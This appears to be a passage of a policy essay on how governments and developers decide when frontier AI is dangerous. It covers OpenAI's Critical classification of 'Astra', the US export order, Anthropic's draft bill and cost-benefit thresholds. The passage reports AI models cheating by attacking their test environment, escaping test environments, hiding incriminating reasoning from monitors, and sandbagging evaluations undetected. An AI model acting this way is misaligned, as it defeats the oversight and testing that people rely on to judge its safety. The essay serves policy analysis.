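Even this relatively sceptical estimate puts the risk at about a hundred times what the reactor standard allows. The comparison is a good argument against treating a risk below 1% as too small to regulate. But the two numbers are produced very differently. Engineers calculate a reactor's risk by estimating how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, then combining the failures that would lead to an accident. Forecasters estimating the risk of an AI takeover have no list of parts or failure rates to work from.

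Even engineers' probability estimates can mislead. The US guideline for severe core damage is less than one case per 10,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, though the US guideline did not apply to the Soviet and Japanese plants. At Fukushima a single tsunami disabled both the main safeguards and their backups, a kind of failure that is easy to underestimate. If a legal limit for AI depended on a probability, developers and regulators would hire forecasters who gave the answers they wanted.

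An actual event is the most convincing trigger, but it also comes latest. It can work if the law applies to events much smaller than the disaster it aims to prevent, just as airlines report near-collisions. The EU requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, which include cybersecurity breaches under the Commission's guidelines. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. Someone also has to notice the event, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice the Hugging Face attack. If the event were a permanent loss of control, nobody would be able to respond after it happened.

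The triggers work better together because their weaknesses differ. Regulators can use compute to decide which models developers must test, and test results to decide which models need strict safeguards. Incidents can then show when the tests missed something.

### Astra, the first model in OpenAI's top class

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. For such a model, the 2025 rule required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

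OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had been running the latest tests for only a few days. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

OpenAI therefore acted before it had proof of danger, because it could not rule danger out. The IAEA uses almost the same standard when it defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". This low standard of proof suits a temporary measure that OpenAI can relax if later tests are reassuring.

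OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

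Experts then tried Astra on well-protected software. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, because a model can't break into a browser by luck. They don't quite show that the model meets the definition, which requires "many" critical systems, while the published examples cover a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's framework allows "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and the company used this to classify its model as more dangerous than the examples alone would prove.

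### Safeguards and release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. For everyone else, the model refuses dangerous requests, and separate systems monitor for misuse and for actions the model takes without permission.

OpenAI had also slowed its own work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. The largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. Monitoring added overhead equal to about 20% of the computing it covered. The classification therefore had real consequences, but smaller-scale training continued, and an outsider could not easily tell whether the slowdown counted as the "halt" in the 2025 rule.

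The evidence that the safeguards work is weaker than the evidence of danger. In tests with prompts designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a good chance of getting past the refusals at least once:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The other systems would then have to catch the attacker. OpenAI says that its safeguards together sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, but *Path to Astra* gives no threshold that others could use to check this claim.

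OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may have recognised the test, a problem that had led Järviniemi and colleagues to leave Astra out of part of their study.

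OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to do badly on an evaluation without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI stresses that it saw this mostly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Even so, a future model in this class could hide dangerous abilities during testing, and a threshold based on such tests would then fail without anyone noticing.

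### The developer as judge

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests, decided that Astra met it and judged its own safeguards good enough for release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi objected to the original version of these rules because nobody below the leadership could veto a release. He compared this with the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, when engineers could advise against the launch but not stop it.

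In the Astra case, OpenAI announced an unwelcome finding within a day, delayed a valuable product and published evidence against its own monitoring, so the case does not show a company hiding a dangerous result. OpenAI also said it would work with government agencies and outside safety groups on the tests.

Nothing obliged OpenAI to behave this way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, so the company was under unusual scrutiny. OpenAI can also change the rules. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework just as its models reached the top thresholds. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before then, and the revision may make them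 stricter. But a regulator who redefined weapons-grade uranium while a company was enriching it would have to explain the change to someone else.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. The company would have to announce the change, remain more careful than the rival and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is reasonable for a single company, since its own restraint may achieve little once others have released the same capability, but it means that the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone.

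### The American order of June 2026

The US government used almost the opposite procedure when it forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market in June. It sent a private "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs an export licence for something it could previously sell freely. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was the first time the government had extended export controls to AI models and access to them.

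Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department relied on a law that lets it require a licence for activities that may help to develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used letters imposing such requirements to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. If that reading is right, the government has already applied a weapons law to an AI model without publishing a finding that the model could help to make a weapon.

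Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that another part of the Commerce Department made such assessments and that the letter had needed no review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). When the department withdrew the controls at the end of June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred only to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). An outsider could not tell from these statements what had made the models dangerous on 12 June or safe by the end of the month.

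The government may have had good evidence. Because publishing the details of a security weakness can help attackers, it could have shown that evidence to a judge or a congressional committee in private. Without such a check, the episode gives the next developer no standard to follow. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the approval process "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

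The process has since become more regular but no more public. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government their models up to 30 days before release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary path.

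### Anthropic's draft bill

Two days before the June order, Anthropic had asked Congress to give the government power to block dangerous models. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating that would make this power very hard to use. The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the level in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

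The bill, the June order and section 51 require very different things of a government:

| | Section 51 (1954) | June 2026 order | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must establish | The substance can release substantial atomic energy, and control serves national security | A risk that they assess themselves and need not publish | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the stated level of harm |
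| Who decides | The regulator, with the president's written agreement | The Commerce Department | A federal court |
| Wait before it takes effect | Thirty days in session, unless waived | None | Until the court rules |

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

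In 1979 the US government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren knew that an order would restrict free speech, but he granted it because wrongly refusing might contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information. The case shows that a court can take an unlikely catastrophe seriously, and that an order quickly becomes useless once the information is out.

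Anthropic has good reason to want a court involved, since it lost two products because of a letter that gave no explanation. The requirement that a risk be imminent is harder to defend. It works for a model that is helping someone prepare an attack, but not for a gradual loss of control, in which a system might seem harmless until people could no longer stop it. Astra would probably not have met the standard, because OpenAI had shown a dangerous ability rather than an imminent attack.

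The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license evaluators. After several days of criticism, Anthropic said its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and it would revise it.

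### The break-even rule

How much proof a government should demand depends on what it wants to do. Let *p* be the probability of disaster without control, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that control removes, and *C* the cost of control. Then:

expected loss without control = p × L

expected loss with control = p × (1 − r) × L + C

Control is worthwhile if the second figure is smaller than the first. Subtracting p × (1 − r) × L from both sides leaves a simple condition:

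p × r × L > C

The loss a control might prevent and the harm it would do must be measured in the same units. For a worldwide halt to more capable AI, this example assumes that delaying treatments for twenty years would cause 12 million deaths and that extinction would cause 8 billion. The probabilities below come from the 2022 tournament, and the values of *r* are assumptions. Someone who expects governments to cheat might set *r* at 10%, and someone who trusts inspections might set it at 50%.

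| | Sceptical figures | Worried figures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction (*p*) | 0.38% | 3% |
| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | 10% | 50% |
| Expected lives saved (*p* × *r* × *L*) | 3 million | 120 million |
| Cost in lives (*C*) | 12 million | 12 million |
| Is a halt worthwhile? | No | Yes |

The sceptic needs to accept only one of the worried side's figures for the halt to be worthwhile. The halt saves an expected 15 million lives if *r* is raised to 50%, or 24 million if *p* is raised to 3%. A dispute about whether inspectors could enforce a treaty can therefore matter as much as one about whether AI is dangerous.

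The case for a halt also depends on how many deaths better AI would prevent. If it would prevent 5% of the world's deaths rather than 1%, the halt would lead to 60 million deaths. A worried person's figures would still justify the halt, but neither of the mixed cases would.

People with different values can reach different answers from the same evidence. Someone who counts future generations might say that extinction would be at least ten times worse than the deaths of everyone alive. A halt would then be the better choice even under the sceptical figures. If the worst that AI could do was to kill 10 million people once, a halt that caused 12 million deaths would not be worthwhile even if the disaster were certain.

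The share of the risk removed, *r*, is the easiest figure to get wrong. A halt that only postponed a dangerous race would remove almost none of the risk, unless researchers used the time to make AI safer. The share can be negative, for example if an attempt to enforce the halt started a nuclear war.

The case for cheaper measures depends much less on these disagreements. Suppose a worldwide register of chips cost $1 billion a year, or $20 billion over twenty years. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, a little less than American agencies usually assume, the register would have to prevent 2,000 deaths to justify its cost. With the superforecasters' probability, it would do so by removing 1/15,000 of the risk. Even if their probability were a hundred times too high, the required reduction would be less than 1%.

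### How sure a government needs to be

Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability of disaster that justifies a measure:

p = C ÷ (r × L)

The threshold is 0.3% for a halt that removes half of the risk, and about 1 in 400,000 for a register that removes a tenth of it. Both are far below the standards courts use for past events, such as "more likely than not" in civil cases. A government that refused to order the halt until extinction was more likely than not would be acting as though extinction would kill only about 48 million people (12 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.5)).

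A court could apply its usual standard by asking whether the evidence makes it more likely than not that a model has a certain dangerous ability, or that the risk of a disaster exceeds 1%. Officials might be able to prove either without proving that a disaster is probable.

The formula should not be the only test, since even a made-up danger assigned a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone yields 8,000 expected deaths. Section 51 requires officials to establish first that a substance has a particular physical ability. An AI law could limit this problem by likewise requiring a demonstrated ability before anyone applied the formula, but that would exclude dangers that tests cannot yet detect.

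### Who has to prove what

Bengio and others want developers to prove that their systems are safe. Developers have the model, the records and the engineers, while a government may not know that the model exists. Having to prove safety also gives developers a reason to fund research into it, whereas if officials had to prove danger, developers would benefit from not investigating it.

The objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody may be able to provide it. A drug company can test a medicine on thousands of patients and count the side effects, but an AI model that usually recognises when it is being tested can pass thousands of tests without being safe. A strict requirement might therefore amount to a ban. Scher and colleagues would accept a ban on superintelligence, but banning ordinary models would be a large sacrifice.

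American developers might also challenge a licensing law under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. American courts generally put the burden of proof on the government when it tries to stop publication in advance, so the legal status of weights could determine who bears that burden.

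A threshold can shift the burden of proof to developers for only some models. Officials would have to show that a model below the threshold is dangerous, while the developer of a model above it would have to show that it is safe. The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP works roughly like this, and OpenAI treated Astra similarly once it could not rule out a Critical ability. Developers of ordinary models would not have to prove anything, and regulators could concentrate on the few models that are plausibly dangerous.

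### The evidence dilemma and if-then commitments

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts with Bengio as chair, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before they are ready.

If-then commitments specify a response before there is evidence that it is needed. Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, the developer of such a model must prevent users from getting that help. People who disagree about when such a model will appear can still agree on the rule, because sceptics expect that developers won't have to act on it for years.

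Anthropic had pledged to halt development if its models outpaced its safety measures, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument is plausible, but it was just as plausible when Anthropic made the pledge. A commitment that gives way to competition will fail in the conditions it was meant for, unless a law or treaty also binds competitors.

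Vague conditions such as "many hardened systems" are another weakness because they leave room for argument when billions of dollars depend on the answer. A legal version could name the tests, who runs them and the score that triggers the rule, and require a review every few months as models improve. It would also need a rule for uncertain results. OpenAI's response to Astra suggests applying the stricter safeguards until further tests settle the question.

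### Who could judge

Nobody who knows enough about frontier models is completely impartial. Developers want to sell them. National institutes such as UK AISI have the skills to test them, but rival countries may suspect the institutes of serving their own governments. Many independent researchers have worked for the companies, or have campaigned for or against regulation.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the broadest attempt at a neutral body. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over US objections. They serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries, and they must disclose conflicts of interest and publish a yearly summary of the evidence. Bengio, a co-chair, has asked governments to license frontier AI, so sceptics may doubt his neutrality, but he is only one of the 40 members.

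The panel could help governments agree on facts, as the UN's climate panel has done, but it is badly suited to classifying a particular model. A yearly report is too slow for models that developers release weeks after testing them. The panel's mandate excludes military uses and does not allow it to tell governments what to do. The panel also cannot compel a company to provide a model or its test records.

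The EU gives its scientific panel a more direct role. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across Europe. Commission officials, who answer to the public, then decide what to do, and they can demand information or evaluate the model themselves.

In nuclear oversight, IAEA inspectors report what they find, the agency's board decides whether a country has broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. AI oversight could be divided in a similar way, with a testing institute establishing what a model can do, a regulator deciding whether to restrict it, and a court reviewing the decision soon afterwards. The institute would need a legal right to test models before release, whereas UK AISI still depends on developers' cooperation for that access.
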